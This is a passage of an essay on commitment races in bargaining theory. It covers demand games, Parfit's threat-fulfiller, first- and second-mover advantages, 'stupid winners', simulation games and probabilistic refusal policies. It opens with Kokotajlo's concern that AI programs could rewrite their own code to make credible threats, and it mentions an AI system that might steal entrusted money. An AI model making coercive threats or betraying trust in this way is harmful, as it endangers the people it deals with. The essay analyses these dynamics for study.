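Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, so we have little reason to expect them among advanced AI systems. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while a program could do so by altering its own code and might also be harder to retaliate against. He adds that people do make brutal threats, especially where no government stops them.

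### What a demand earns

The early committer's gain is easiest to calculate in the demand game, with $10 to divide in whole dollars. Suppose Ann commits to demanding d dollars, and Bob is certain to learn this and choose his best response. If d is less than 10, he asks for the remaining 10 − d dollars, and Ann earns d. Her best safe demand is therefore $9, which earns her $4 more than an even split.

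But Ann may not get an even split if she doesn't commit. If Bob would then commit to $9, she would get only $1, so being first is worth $8 to her. An agent that would be content with half may therefore still join the race. The total is still $10, so Ann's gain comes from Bob's share, and anything they spend on trying to be first reduces their combined payoff.

A demand of $10 isn't safe for Ann, because Bob then gets nothing whatever he asks for. He has no reason to choose $0 over a higher request, and any higher request leaves Ann with nothing too. She would have to be more than 90 percent confident that he would ask for $0 to prefer demanding $10 to a sure $9. If he picked one of the eleven possible demands at random, she would earn about 91 cents on average.

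Ann's largest safe demand depends on the smallest unit of money. If the players can divide the $10 into cents, she can safely demand $9.99. If they can divide it without limit, there is no largest safe demand, since she could always ask for slightly more and still leave Bob something. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an indifferent player accepts, which is why the player who makes the only offer often gets the entire sum in textbook results.

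### Parfit's threat-fulfiller

The philosopher Derek Parfit described much the same advantage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), 35 years before Kokotajlo. He imagines people who are transparent, meaning they can't lie convincingly, and never self-denying, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them then becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him.

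Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. If I say that I will do X unless you do Y, this is a warning if X would be bad for you but not for me, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. Ann's commitment to $9 contains a threat by this definition, because if Bob asks for $5, she will hold to her demand and both will get nothing, although she could have had $5 by backing down.

Suppose several people cooperate and share the benefits, and one person's help is essential to any further benefits. If that person is a threat-fulfiller, he can refuse to help unless he gets the largest share. The others can see that he means it, and rejecting his demand would be worse for them, so they agree.

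In Parfit's case My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One of them has a bomb that could destroy the island and becomes a threat-fulfiller. He forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to set off the bomb. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. His only limit is that he must leave his victim a life worth living, or the victim would have no reason to give in. For the same reason, it is safe to demand $9 but not $10.

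The victim can escape by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Parfit notes that the man with the bomb "foolishly" failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change. If he had thought of this, he could have tried to block the escape in advance, and the victim would have needed to change even earlier. Parfit doesn't develop this into a race, but his example already gives each side a reason to commit before the other.

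Parfit does reach a conclusion about groups that resembles Kokotajlo's. Becoming trustworthy can benefit everyone, because people who keep agreements can create things they otherwise couldn't. A threat-fulfiller gains only by making someone else worse off, and gains most when nobody else ignores threats. It could therefore be better for each person, whatever the others do, to become someone who fulfills their own threats and ignores other people's, yet worse for all of them if everyone did. He adds that nobody would gain from the change if it caused everyone else to make it too. He thinks this is unlikely in a large society, but it is a more realistic worry for two agents who reason alike.

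### Games in which it pays to be second

In August 2009, during an online discussion of his timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky said that moving second in logical time always seemed to be a disadvantage. He asked for counterexamples, and other participants soon found some.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the other's move always wins. If the winner takes $10 and the players split it if they tie, the second mover gets $10 and the first mover gets nothing. Two players who choose at random without seeing each other's move average $5 each.

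Yudkowsky replied that one could describe the responder as moving first, with the rule "rock if you play scissors" and so on. The test for logical order has the same ambiguity between choosing a rule and choosing an act. Another participant pointed out that such a rule is useless if the opponent's move depends on a calculation the responder can't do, such as finding a very distant digit of pi. The outcome of this game depends on who can predict whom.

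The discussion also produced a version for computer programs. Each program can read the other's code, both have the same limited computing time, and neither can generate random numbers. A good strategy is to start from an arbitrary number chosen by the programmer, scramble it repeatedly until time has almost run out, and then turn the result into a move. The opponent can't compute the result early enough to use it. These programs therefore benefit from deciding late, unlike agents in a commitment race, who stop thinking so they can commit early.

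Some military choices are similar. If a general can defend only one of two mountain passes, an attacker who knows which one is defended will use the other, but if the general learns the attacker's choice first, he can block it. It is again better to be later in logical time, though being earlier by the clock can still help. For example, an army that has occupied a hill leaves its enemy to choose between an assault with heavy casualties and giving up the hill, much like a driver who has thrown out her steering wheel.

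Haggling can also favor the second mover if neither side is sure of the fair price. Suppose a seller thinks an old clock is worth about $50. If the buyer opens with an offer of $200, the seller learns that it may be worth more and asks for $400. If the seller had spoken first, the buyer might have bought the clock for $50. In the $10 game, both sides already know the sum, so neither learns anything about its size from the other's demand.

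Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, analyzed this effect in a model of two firms. The first firm chooses its output using private information about demand, and the second can infer that information from the choice. The leader reduces its output to make demand look weak, but the follower still works out the truth. Over a wide range of conditions, the follower ends up better off than the leader, even though moving first would otherwise be an advantage in this type of game.

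### The general condition

Two simple markets show what usually decides whether it is better to lead or follow. In both, the firms have no costs, and the follower sees what the leader has done.

In the first market, the firms choose quantities, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If one firm chooses first, it knows that the follower will produce half of what remains of the 12 units, so it produces 6. The follower produces 3, the price falls to $3, and the leader earns $18 while the follower earns $9.

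In the other market, the firms set prices. Customers buy 24 units in total, 12 from each firm if the prices are equal, and one unit shifts to the cheaper firm for each dollar of difference. If the firms choose at the same time, each charges $12 and earns $144. A leader knows that the follower will charge $6 plus half the leader's price, so it charges $18 and the follower charges $15. The leader sells 9 units and earns $162, while the follower sells 15 and earns $225.

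| Game | Each player if both move at once | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing $10 | $5, if they split it evenly | $9 | $1 |
| Chicken | $1.80 on average, if both randomize | $9 | $1 |
| Choosing quantities | $16 | $18 | $9 |
| Choosing prices | $144 | $162 | $225 |
| Rock-paper-scissors for $10 | $5 on average | $0 | $10 |

In both markets, the leader changes its own behavior to get a better response from the follower. When the firms choose quantities, the leader produces more, which makes the follower produce less and earn less. When they set prices, the leader charges more, and the follower gains because it can also charge more while still undercutting the leader.

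Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, for two similar firms, whether it is better to lead or follow depends on whether each firm's best action rises or falls when the other's rises. Economists call the actions strategic substitutes if it falls, as with quantities, and strategic complements if it rises, as with these prices. The leader does better when actions are strategic substitutes, and the follower does better when they are strategic complements. This is true whether the firms choose quantities or prices. *Demand-Induced Endogenous Price Leadership* covers cases in which prices are strategic substitutes, where both firms would rather move at the same time than follow.

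*Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann, 2010) gives a more general condition. Let Πᵢ be player i's payoff, xᵢ player i's action and xⱼ the other player's action. The sign of ∂Πᵢ/∂xⱼ shows whether an increase in xⱼ helps or hurts player i, and the sign of ∂²Πᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ shows whether it raises or lowers player i's best action.

Suppose that more of either player's action helps the other, or that more of either player's action hurts the other. A player for whom the second sign is negative would then rather move simultaneously than follow, and a player for whom it is positive would rather follow. Both preferences reverse if one player's action helps the other but the other's action hurts the first.

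In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) proved that in a broad class of symmetric games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. Either both players therefore want to go first or both want to go second, so they can't easily agree on an order.

These conditions assume that the simultaneous game has only one equilibrium. The demand game and Chicken have several, so the theorems don't strictly cover them, but the pattern is the same as with quantities. A higher demand from Bob can only hurt Ann, and it lowers the most she can safely ask for. In rock-paper-scissors, the moves can't be ranked from low to high, and leading is a disadvantage for a different reason. A leader can usually do at least as well as in simultaneous play by choosing the action it would have chosen there. But the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors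 is to choose at random, which doesn't protect the leader once the other player has seen the result.

Players who can choose when to move don't always end up racing. In Hamilton and Slutsky's *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (1988), each firm chooses whether to move early or late before it decides what to do. If both choose the same time, they play the simultaneous game. In the quantity example above, a firm does better by moving early whatever the other does, because it earns $18 instead of $16 if the other moves late and $16 instead of $9 if the other moves early. Both therefore move early and earn $16 each, so the contest over timing costs them nothing. In the price example, one firm leads and the other follows, and both earn more than $144, although each would rather follow.

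In the first version of the model, a firm that moves early chooses its quantity after learning whether the other firm is also moving early. Hamilton and Slutsky also considered a version in which it chooses without knowing this. If both firms then produce the leader's 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. This version is much closer to a commitment race, because moving early benefits a firm only if the other has waited.

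The weaker side can gain by moving first and competing less aggressively. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann apply their condition to contests in which two rivals spend effort to win a prize and one is the favorite. Near the equilibrium of the simultaneous contest, the favorite responds to more effort from its rival by making more effort itself, while the underdog responds by making less. When the two can choose their timing, the underdog moves first in order to make less effort than it would in a simultaneous contest. The favorite then eases off as well, and both are better off.

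## Does the weaker reasoner win?

The weaker reasoner sometimes wins, but in most of the examples below the winner gains by making a fixed demand that the other side knows about, which a strong reasoner can also do. Reasoning ability can look like a handicap in games like Chicken or the demand game because a weak reasoner often seems to be the first mover. It can't work out what its opponent will do, so it can't respond to it.

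### The argument about "stupid winners"

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009. In an exchange with him that month, Yudkowsky remarked that moving second seemed to be a disadvantage. Yudkowsky held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, because it can always use less power than it has and follow the strategy it would have followed if it had known less. If an agent wishes it were weaker, he thought, something is wrong with how it makes decisions. He added that if both players want to be logically first, probably neither will be.

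Dai answered that an agent following timeless decision theory may not be free to use less computing power. Its choice may be correlated with its opponent's, so if it decides to think less, a similar opponent will do the same and neither will gain. The opponent may also doubt that the agent is thinking less, because it can't simulate the agent to check. But an agent that simply has little computing power, and whose opponent knows this, seems to get the first move automatically. Dai called such agents "stupid winners" and asked why timeless decision theory produced them. He wondered whether he was making the same mistake as people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and then ask why the supposedly foolish people who take only one keep getting rich.

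Yudkowsky called computing power a "red herring". He said his theory needs very little computation in simple problems. In his view, the two agents are contesting whose decision depends on whose, and running out of computing power first doesn't settle that. He thought it would be odd for agents to compete at being stupid, and he did not accept that his theory led to stupid winners. He allowed that creatures whom evolution had made irrational might manage to move first, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel and doesn't care what the other driver has already decided. Dai suggested that a lack of computing power might count as this sort of irrationality, but Yudkowsky replied that he meant something much crazier.

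Dai's claim requires that the opponent know about the weakness, and Yudkowsky's first reply doesn't address this. Suppose Ann, a strong reasoner, has decided to demand $9 of the $10, and Bob thinks she will demand either $9 or $5. If he asks for $1, he gets it in both cases. If he asks for $5, he gets it only if she asks for $5 too. He therefore asks for $1 only if he is more than 80 percent sure that she will demand $9. Bob can easily be that sure about a machine he knows can only print "9", but Ann has to convince him that she hasn't kept the option of asking for $5, so her strength hurts her here only by making her demand harder to believe.

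### Slepnev's game

The opening puzzle, in which a person takes $9 from a perfect predictor, comes from a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use it to test a version of updateless decision theory that works by searching for proofs. This version is a program that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its available choices in turn, looking for a proof that the choice would lead to that outcome. It adopts the first choice for which it finds a proof.

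The human player has heard only that the program is a very powerful predictor, so he reasons that if he writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1. He writes 9. The program can simulate him, so it can prove what he will write. It looks for a choice that would earn it $10, then $9, and so on, but finds none until $1, so it writes 1.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. In this game, the better predictor loses to the "dumber" agent, almost as if the human's inability to predict the program gave him an "epistemic high ground". They present the game as a case where the theory picks the wrong policy even though it can find every proof it needs.

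The human still correctly expects the program to write 1. He knows that it will ask for whatever he leaves, while the program predicts only the 9 he will actually write. A first mover needs to know the other player's rule to work out what each possible demand would earn, and the human can learn that rule without being able to run the program.

His knowledge doesn't have to be certain either. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, reduces the sum to $3, so each player in effect asks for $1 or $2. Commenters pointed out that the result is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. If the predictor foresees a demand for $2 with probability p and otherwise asks for $2 itself, the demand earns $2p on average. Asking for $1 earns $1 for certain, so demanding $2 is better whenever p is above one half. Suppose that in the $10 game, a predictor who fails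 to foresee a demand for $9 asks for $5. Demanding $9 then earns $9p on average, while asking for $5 earns a certain $5, so demanding $9 is better if p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

Slepnev listed the "stupid winner paradox" among the open problems of decision theory. Another participant in the discussion argued that there was nothing to explain, because the problem just stipulates that the weaker player is a rock with "$9" written on it, and the best anyone can do against such a rock is take the remaining dollar. Thirteen years later, Dai objected that the weaker player is not a rock, because this player reasons his way to the number. He writes 9 only because he expects his opponent to find out what he has decided, treat it as given and choose the best response.

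This disagreement affects how much the program's behavior costs it. Against a rock, taking $1 is the best the program can do. Dai's reasoner, however, demands $9 because the program takes whatever is left, so if the alternative was an even split, that habit costs the program $4. Slepnev's human is clearly like Dai's reasoner. His number doesn't depend on the program's number, which makes him logically first by the earlier test, but it does depend on what he has heard about how the program decides.

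### Agent Simulates Predictor

Computing power can also hurt an agent when nobody is bargaining. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction exactly. As before, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expects the agent not to take the open box, which holds $1,000.

The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that the agent will compute the prediction and then treat it as settled. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the prediction was. The predictor therefore expects the agent to take both and leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that couldn't compute the prediction could have taken only the closed box and received $1,000,000.

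As in Slepnev's game, the weaker party succeeds by knowing how the stronger one responds to information. But this predictor has nothing at stake, so nobody gains when the agent loses. The agent loses because it always uses its power. Slepnev remarked that the formal versions of updateless decision theory at the time included no concept of "stop thinking". When someone suggested that the agent could decide not to compute the prediction, he replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that would handle this case automatically.

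In 2009, Dai described a related case in which the weaker party loses too. Two similar agents play a single prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. An updateless second player may cooperate because it regards the two choices as linked. But if it has enough computing power to simulate the first player exactly, it is certain of the first player's move. Dai argued that this certainty removes the link, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so both get $1 instead of $2.

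Someone asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection. Dai replied that in his version of the theory the player had no choice, because a separate part of the program determined how much to compute, and the theory did not optimize that part.

### A piece of cardboard

Yudkowsky's fullest reply to Dai concerned a population of agents who meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. Most follow timeless decision theory and cooperate, since they expect to meet others like themselves. Dai argued that it might then be better to be an agent who follows causal decision theory and defects. Yudkowsky answered that this amounts to adding players made of cardboard with "D", for "defect", written on them.

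Suppose 10 percent of the players are cardboard and the payoffs are the same as above. The timeless agents earn $1.80 on average by cooperating, compared with $1 if they all defected, so they keep cooperating. The cardboard players earn $2.80 on average. Yudkowsky accepted that cardboard could come out ahead but denied that this made it smarter or more rational. If more than half the players were cardboard, the timeless agents would do better by defecting, and everyone would get $1.

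Yudkowsky said that an "authorless" piece of cardboard really does go logically first, because nothing about its opponent affects what is written on it. But it can't adapt to a more complicated situation. Cardboard with "take only the closed box" written on it does better in Newcomb's problem than a causal agent, but someone had to choose those words. If Dai chooses to write "D" because he expects timeless agents to cooperate anyway, his choice depends on how they reason. Yudkowsky therefore questioned treating the result as mere cardboard that is entitled to go first.

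This is a good reply to the idea that one can get the first move just by declaring oneself simple. It works less well against the case of Slepnev's human, who also reasons about his opponent and still gets $9. The program responds to the number he writes, and would respond the same way if the number had come from a rock. Yudkowsky said the real gap was in his own theory, which had no complete account of logical order. Dai agreed that such an account was a big part of what was missing, but guessed that it wouldn't fully solve the problem of stupid winners.

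Another participant thought disguise had a limit. If clever agents can make themselves look like cardboard, anyone who meets cardboard will suspect it is a clever agent in disguise, so real cardboard becomes less credible too. The participant concluded that first-mover positions are limited, so agents would have to divide them among themselves.

### Weak, inflexible, or known to be so

"Stupid" in "stupid winners" conflates being a weak reasoner, being unable to change a demand, and having an opponent who knows about it. The table separates these three conditions in the $10 demand game. Bob chooses the best response to what he knows about Ann, and he asks for $5 if he knows nothing.

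| Ann | Weak? | Demand fixed? | Does Bob know? | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow thinker who waits for Bob's number and asks for the rest | Yes | No | Yes | $1 |
| A slow thinker who can only ask for $9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $9 |
| A brilliant thinker who writes down $9, shows Bob and leaves the room | No | Yes | Yes | $9 |
| A slow thinker who can only ask for $9 | Yes | Yes | No | $0 |
| A slow thinker who can only ask for $3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $3 |

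Ann's intelligence makes no difference once her demand is fixed at $9 and Bob knows it. If she is weak but flexible, she gets $1, because Bob can exploit her rule just as Slepnev's human exploits the program's. If her demand is fixed but Bob doesn't know, they clash. A fixed demand gets Ann only the amount demanded, so reasoning is still useful for choosing that amount, as the last row shows.

Weakness matters when it produces one of the other two conditions. An agent that can't predict its opponent can't respond to a commitment it hasn't been shown, so it may be inflexible without trying. Its inability may also be easier to verify than a clever agent's promise. But an agent too weak to simulate anyone can often still read a contract. If Bob shows such an agent a binding demand for $9 before it has settled on its own demand, and it then takes $1, its weakness has gained it nothing.

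A commenter on the $3 version of the game gave the extreme example of a rock resting on the gas pedal, which would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Others objected that a rock doesn't win anything, because it has no preferences, and that its real advantage is having nothing to lose. The commenter replied that one could equally well describe the rock as wanting to win but being unable to act on that desire, since it would behave the same way. Either way, a driver who wants to imitate the rock still has the usual problem of making a commitment that others believe.

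Being known can be a disadvantage. The cardboard marked "D" profits because the timeless agents can't tell it from one of their own. If they could, they would defect against it and it would earn only $1. A player who exploits trust this way has to stay hidden, but a bargainer who makes a fixed demand needs the other side to see it. Even then, the demand succeeds only if the other side gives way, which a strong reasoner may refuse to do.

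### When a player can pay to simulate the other

Slepnev's program never decides whether to simulate the human. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets one player, the simulator, choose whether to give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. A player who simulates then chooses a best response, so the model leaves out the possibility of simulating and still refusing to give way.

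If c is negative, the simulator is paid to look, so it always does. The simulated player then becomes the leader and picks the action that gives it the highest payoff once the simulator responds. This can hurt the simulator, as in the following game, where the simulator chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator plays Down and gets 2. But if the simulator always simulates the other player, Left leads to Down and earns the other player 1, while Right leads to Up and earns it 2. The other player therefore chooses Right, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2.

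The simulator can lose even when looking is voluntary and reduces its payoff. If looking reduces its payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator looks half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the other player chooses Left 5 percent of the time. The simulator earns 0.95 and the other player earns 2, so the weaker reasoner wins. The original equilibrium, in which nobody looks and the simulator earns 2, also still exists.

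The survival of the original equilibrium follows from a general result. Kovařík and his coauthors define the value of information as how much the simulator would gain by knowing the other player's action before choosing its own. An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium exactly when c is at least this large. If neither player randomizes, the simulator already knows what the other will do in equilibrium, so the information is worth nothing and the equilibrium survives for any c of zero or more.

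An even split of $10 is an equilibrium of this kind. If Bob expects Ann to ask for $5, he has no reason to pay to check, and if he isn't going to check, she would get nothing by asking for $9. A split of $9 for Ann and $1 for Bob is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. The ability to simulate therefore doesn't force Bob to accept $1, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

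In another equilibrium, Bob sometimes looks. Suppose looking costs him 10 cents, and he would not ask for $0 if he saw Ann demanding $10. Ann asks for $9 one time in ten and for $5 otherwise. Bob looks five times in nine and otherwise asks for $5 without looking. Asking for $9 succeeds only when he looks, so it earns Ann an average of $9 × 5/9 = $5, the same as asking for half. Bob earns $4.50 on average whether or not he looks. If looking gets cheaper, Ann asks for $9 less often, and the result approaches an even split. Bob gets 50 cents less than an even split here, compared with $4 less if Ann could count on him to look every time.

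In Chicken, the simulator's loss depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Kovařík and colleagues note that paying a player to simulate its opponent removes that player's favorite equilibrium and the one in which both players randomize. With payoffs of $9, $5, $1 and $0, the simulator is left with $1. It loses $8 if it would otherwise have gone straight while its opponent swerved, 80 cents if both would have randomized, and nothing if it would have swerved anyway.

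In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate the opponent never leaves a player worse off in equilibrium. This ability can hurt a player only in games where the two players' interests partly coincide, as in bargaining, where both want to avoid a clash.

In some games, both players gain when one can simulate the other. In the main example from 2023, a customer can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system, which may cooperate and earn each side $25,000, or steal the money. Without simulation, she keeps the money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system, then in one equilibrium it cooperates 93 percent of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

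### Predicting the odds but not the move

This result changes if the simulated player can randomize unpredictably. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probability of each of the other player's actions. In the paper's example, an investor can lend $100,000 to a borrower whose program acts for him. If the program cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, the borrower keeps the investor's $100,000. The investor can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the program is to cooperate.

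If the borrower's program cooperates with probability p, lending earns the lender 120p − 100 on average, in thousands of dollars, which is positive when p is above 5/6. Once she has paid $2,000 for the simulation, she can't recover it, so she will lend to any program with p above 5/6. The borrower has no reason to offer one that cooperates more often than it must to get the loan. But at 5/6 the lender only breaks even on the loan and has lost the $2,000. She foresees this and doesn't simulate. Without a simulation, the borrower would do best with a program that always defects, so she doesn't lend either.

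The borrower is in much the same position as Slepnev's human, who takes as much as his opponent will tolerate. Slepnev's program simulates him anyway, because it loses nothing by doing so. But the investor stops looking if looking isn't worthwhile, and the borrower then can't gain from being predictable.

The investor does better if she has a good alternative. Suppose she can also make a safer loan, which earns each side $10,000 if the program cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers the full loan only if the program cooperates at least 88 percent of the time. The borrower wants the full loan, so his program has to cooperate that often, and she gains about $5,900 before paying for the simulation. There is then an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and both sides profit. She has no more computing power than before, but the borrower now has to leave her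 at least as much as she could get from the safer loan.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of the negative result. If the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying, and never chooses a reply that leaves both players worse off than another would, then simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both players than all the original ones. They also prove that deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so probably no efficient general method exists.

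This fits with the result in *The Fragility of Commitment* on followers who must give up some payoff to observe the leader's move, but such results depend on the details of the model. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models a contest in which the second mover chooses how many resources to use to observe the first mover more precisely. In one equilibrium with randomization, commitment keeps its full value, and the first mover earns even more than in the standard contest with perfect observation.

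### When thinking itself has a price

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, counts all computation against an agent's payoff, including the computation that produces the agent's own move. It starts from a one-player game in which the player must say whether a number is prime. If a right answer is worth $10 and the calculation costs $12, the player does better not to calculate, but standard game theory implies that the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is.

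In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on both the outcome and how much computation the program uses. The paper defines a computational Nash equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would gain by switching to another program.

In the demand game, this definition rules out the pairing that makes Slepnev's game look paradoxical. Suppose Ann's program always prints 9, while Bob's spends 10 cents simulating it and then prints 1. Bob would do better with a program that prints 1 without simulating anything. In an equilibrium where Ann always demands $9, both programs are therefore simple, and the stronger reasoner has no use for its ability to simulate. Two programs that always print 5 are also in equilibrium. However, the definition assumes each player's program is already the best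 reply to the other's, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to compute to find out whom it is facing.

Some games in this framework have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that randomizing carries a larger penalty for computation than always playing the same move. A player who randomizes could do at least as well, and avoid the extra penalty, by always playing the move that does best against the opponent. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one would want to change. Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium does exist if randomizing carries no penalty and a program can compute all the relevant probabilities. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a later version of the work, they use penalties for computation to explain how people behave in games such as the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

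### Repeated games against a simple machine

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989) has the result closest to Dai's stupid winners. It models a game between a player with no limits on its reasoning and one that must use a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. The machine must be able to get from any state to any other, so it can't punish its opponent forever for one early move. The unlimited player can therefore experiment safely, work out which machine it is facing and respond as well as possible.

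This gives the unlimited player a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every machine. In some games, the weaker player can again profit from knowing how the stronger one will respond, by choosing a machine to which the best response is a concession. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. In a repeated demand game, for example, the weaker player could choose a machine that demands $9 in every round, and the unlimited player would learn to demand $1.

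The weaker reasoner's advantage disappears if the repeated game is zero-sum. The unlimited player can then hold the machine's long-run payoff down to the amount the machine could guarantee itself against any opponent. But a player must be much stronger than its opponent to exploit it in such games. Ben-Porath (1993) showed in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that when both players use automata in a zero-sum game, the value of the repeated game approaches that of the game played once as both machines grow, even if one machine's size is a polynomial function of the other's, such as its square or cube.

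## Should the late mover yield?

Whether the late mover should yield depends mostly on whether its policy influenced the demand. If Ann would have demanded $9 whatever Bob was like, he loses a dollar by refusing. But if she demanded $9 only because she expected him to yield, he could have had $5 by being someone who refuses.

A best responder takes the dollar in both cases. Bob could instead refuse every demand above $5. Yudkowsky proposed a milder policy, in which Bob refuses just often enough that Ann gains nothing by asking for more than half.

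### Three policies

Suppose Ann demands d dollars of the $10, where d is more than 5, and Bob thinks an even split is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob accepts with a probability just under 5/d, and if he refuses, both get nothing. The probability that he accepts is just under 83 percent for a demand of $6 and just under 56 percent for $9. The table gives the average payoffs.

| Bob's policy | Ann demands $6: Ann gets | Ann demands $6: Bob gets | Ann demands $9: Ann gets | Ann demands $9: Bob gets |
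|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | $6 | $4 | $9 | $1 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept with probability just under 5/d | Just under $5 | About $3.33 | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

Under the rule, Ann gets d dollars with probability about 5/d, so she averages about $5 whatever she demands. Bob gets 10 − d dollars with the same probability. If Ann demands $6, following the rule costs Bob 67 cents compared with yielding, while refusing outright would cost him $4. The two costs are 86 cents and $3 if she demands $7, 75 cents and $2 at $8, and 44 cents and $1 at $9.

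If Bob accepted with probability exactly 5/d, Ann would be indifferent between asking for $5 and asking for more, so he has to accept slightly less often. If he accepts one percentage point less often, a demand for $6 earns her $4.94 on average and a demand for $9 earns her $4.91. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the Ultimatum Game to what a group of voters can get from a candidate, has a version in which this reduction grows with the demand. Bob accepts a demand for $6 with probability 5/6 − ε and a demand for $7 with probability 5/7 − 2ε, where ε is small. If ε is one percentage point and the pattern continues, a demand for $9 earns Ann only $4.64 on average.

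Yudkowsky presented the rule in a work of fiction, as a lesson for children. According to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the teachers in the lesson insist that the rule isn't meant to retaliate, because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. If Ann sincerely believes that she deserves $6, the rule still lets the deal go through about five times in six, while outright refusal always prevents it.

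Good reasoners can have reason to throw some money away, because Stuart Armstrong proved that no method of bargaining can both avoid all waste and give the parties no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky later designed his rule to waste as little as possible while still giving nobody a reason to exaggerate what they consider fair.

The rule also works for a proposer. In Yudkowsky's example, a responder threatens to leave both sides with nothing unless the proposer offers at least $6. The proposer offers $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so demanding $6 gets the responder slightly less on average than asking for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help the responder, because the probability depends on the size of the demand, not on when the responder committed to it.

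### When demanding $9 pays

Ann has a harder decision if she can't tell which policy a responder follows. Suppose everyone accepts an even split, and a fraction y of responders yield to any demand. If the others always refuse a $9 demand, making that demand earns her $9y on average. This is better than the certain $5 from an even split only if y is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

If all the responders who don't yield follow Yudkowsky's rule, Ann risks very little by demanding $9 instead of an even split of $5. With a margin of one percentage point, she earns an average of $4.91 from those who follow the rule and $9 from those who yield. Demanding $9 is then worthwhile if just over 2 percent of responders yield.

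| How often the others accept $1 | What each of them gets on average | Share of yielders above which demanding $9 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.00 | 55.6% |
| 25% of the time | $0.25 | 40.7% |
| 50% of the time | $0.50 | 11.1% |
| 54.6% of the time | $0.55 | 2.2% |

The milder rule therefore costs a responder less than outright refusal but also deters less. Facing a demand for $9, a responder who accepts half the time instead of 54.6 percent gives up only about 5 cents on average, but Ann then needs five times as many yielders. Being equally strict about a demand for $6 would cost about 18 cents, because each refusal gives up $4 instead of $1.

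A large demand can be profitable even if the softer responders sometimes reject it. Suppose most responders have a 70 percent chance of accepting $3, so demanding $7 earns Ann an average of $4.90 from them. The others have a 90 percent chance of accepting, which earns her an average of $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is of the softer kind, Ann does better on average by demanding $7 than by taking $5 in an even split.

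All this assumes that Ann knows only what responders are like in general. If she can predict each responder, she demands $9 from those who yield and $5 from those who follow the rule. Even a tiny margin then protects a responder who follows the rule, no matter how many others yield.

When Ann can't tell responders apart, those who would refuse a $9 demand can protect those who would yield. If enough would refuse, she asks everyone for $5. If too few would, she asks everyone for $9, and the yielders get $1 while the refusers get nothing. Each responder would therefore prefer to let others refuse, unless their own policy changes how much she asks for.

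Outsiders can also deter demands by punishing the people who make them, even when most victims would give in. Kokotajlo thinks most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most places because governments suppress it.

### What Bob needs to believe

Bob can also work out whether resisting is worthwhile for him alone. Suppose Ann will demand either $5 or some larger amount d. With probability v, she predicts Bob's policy and chooses whichever demand pays her more against it. Otherwise, she demands d whatever he does.

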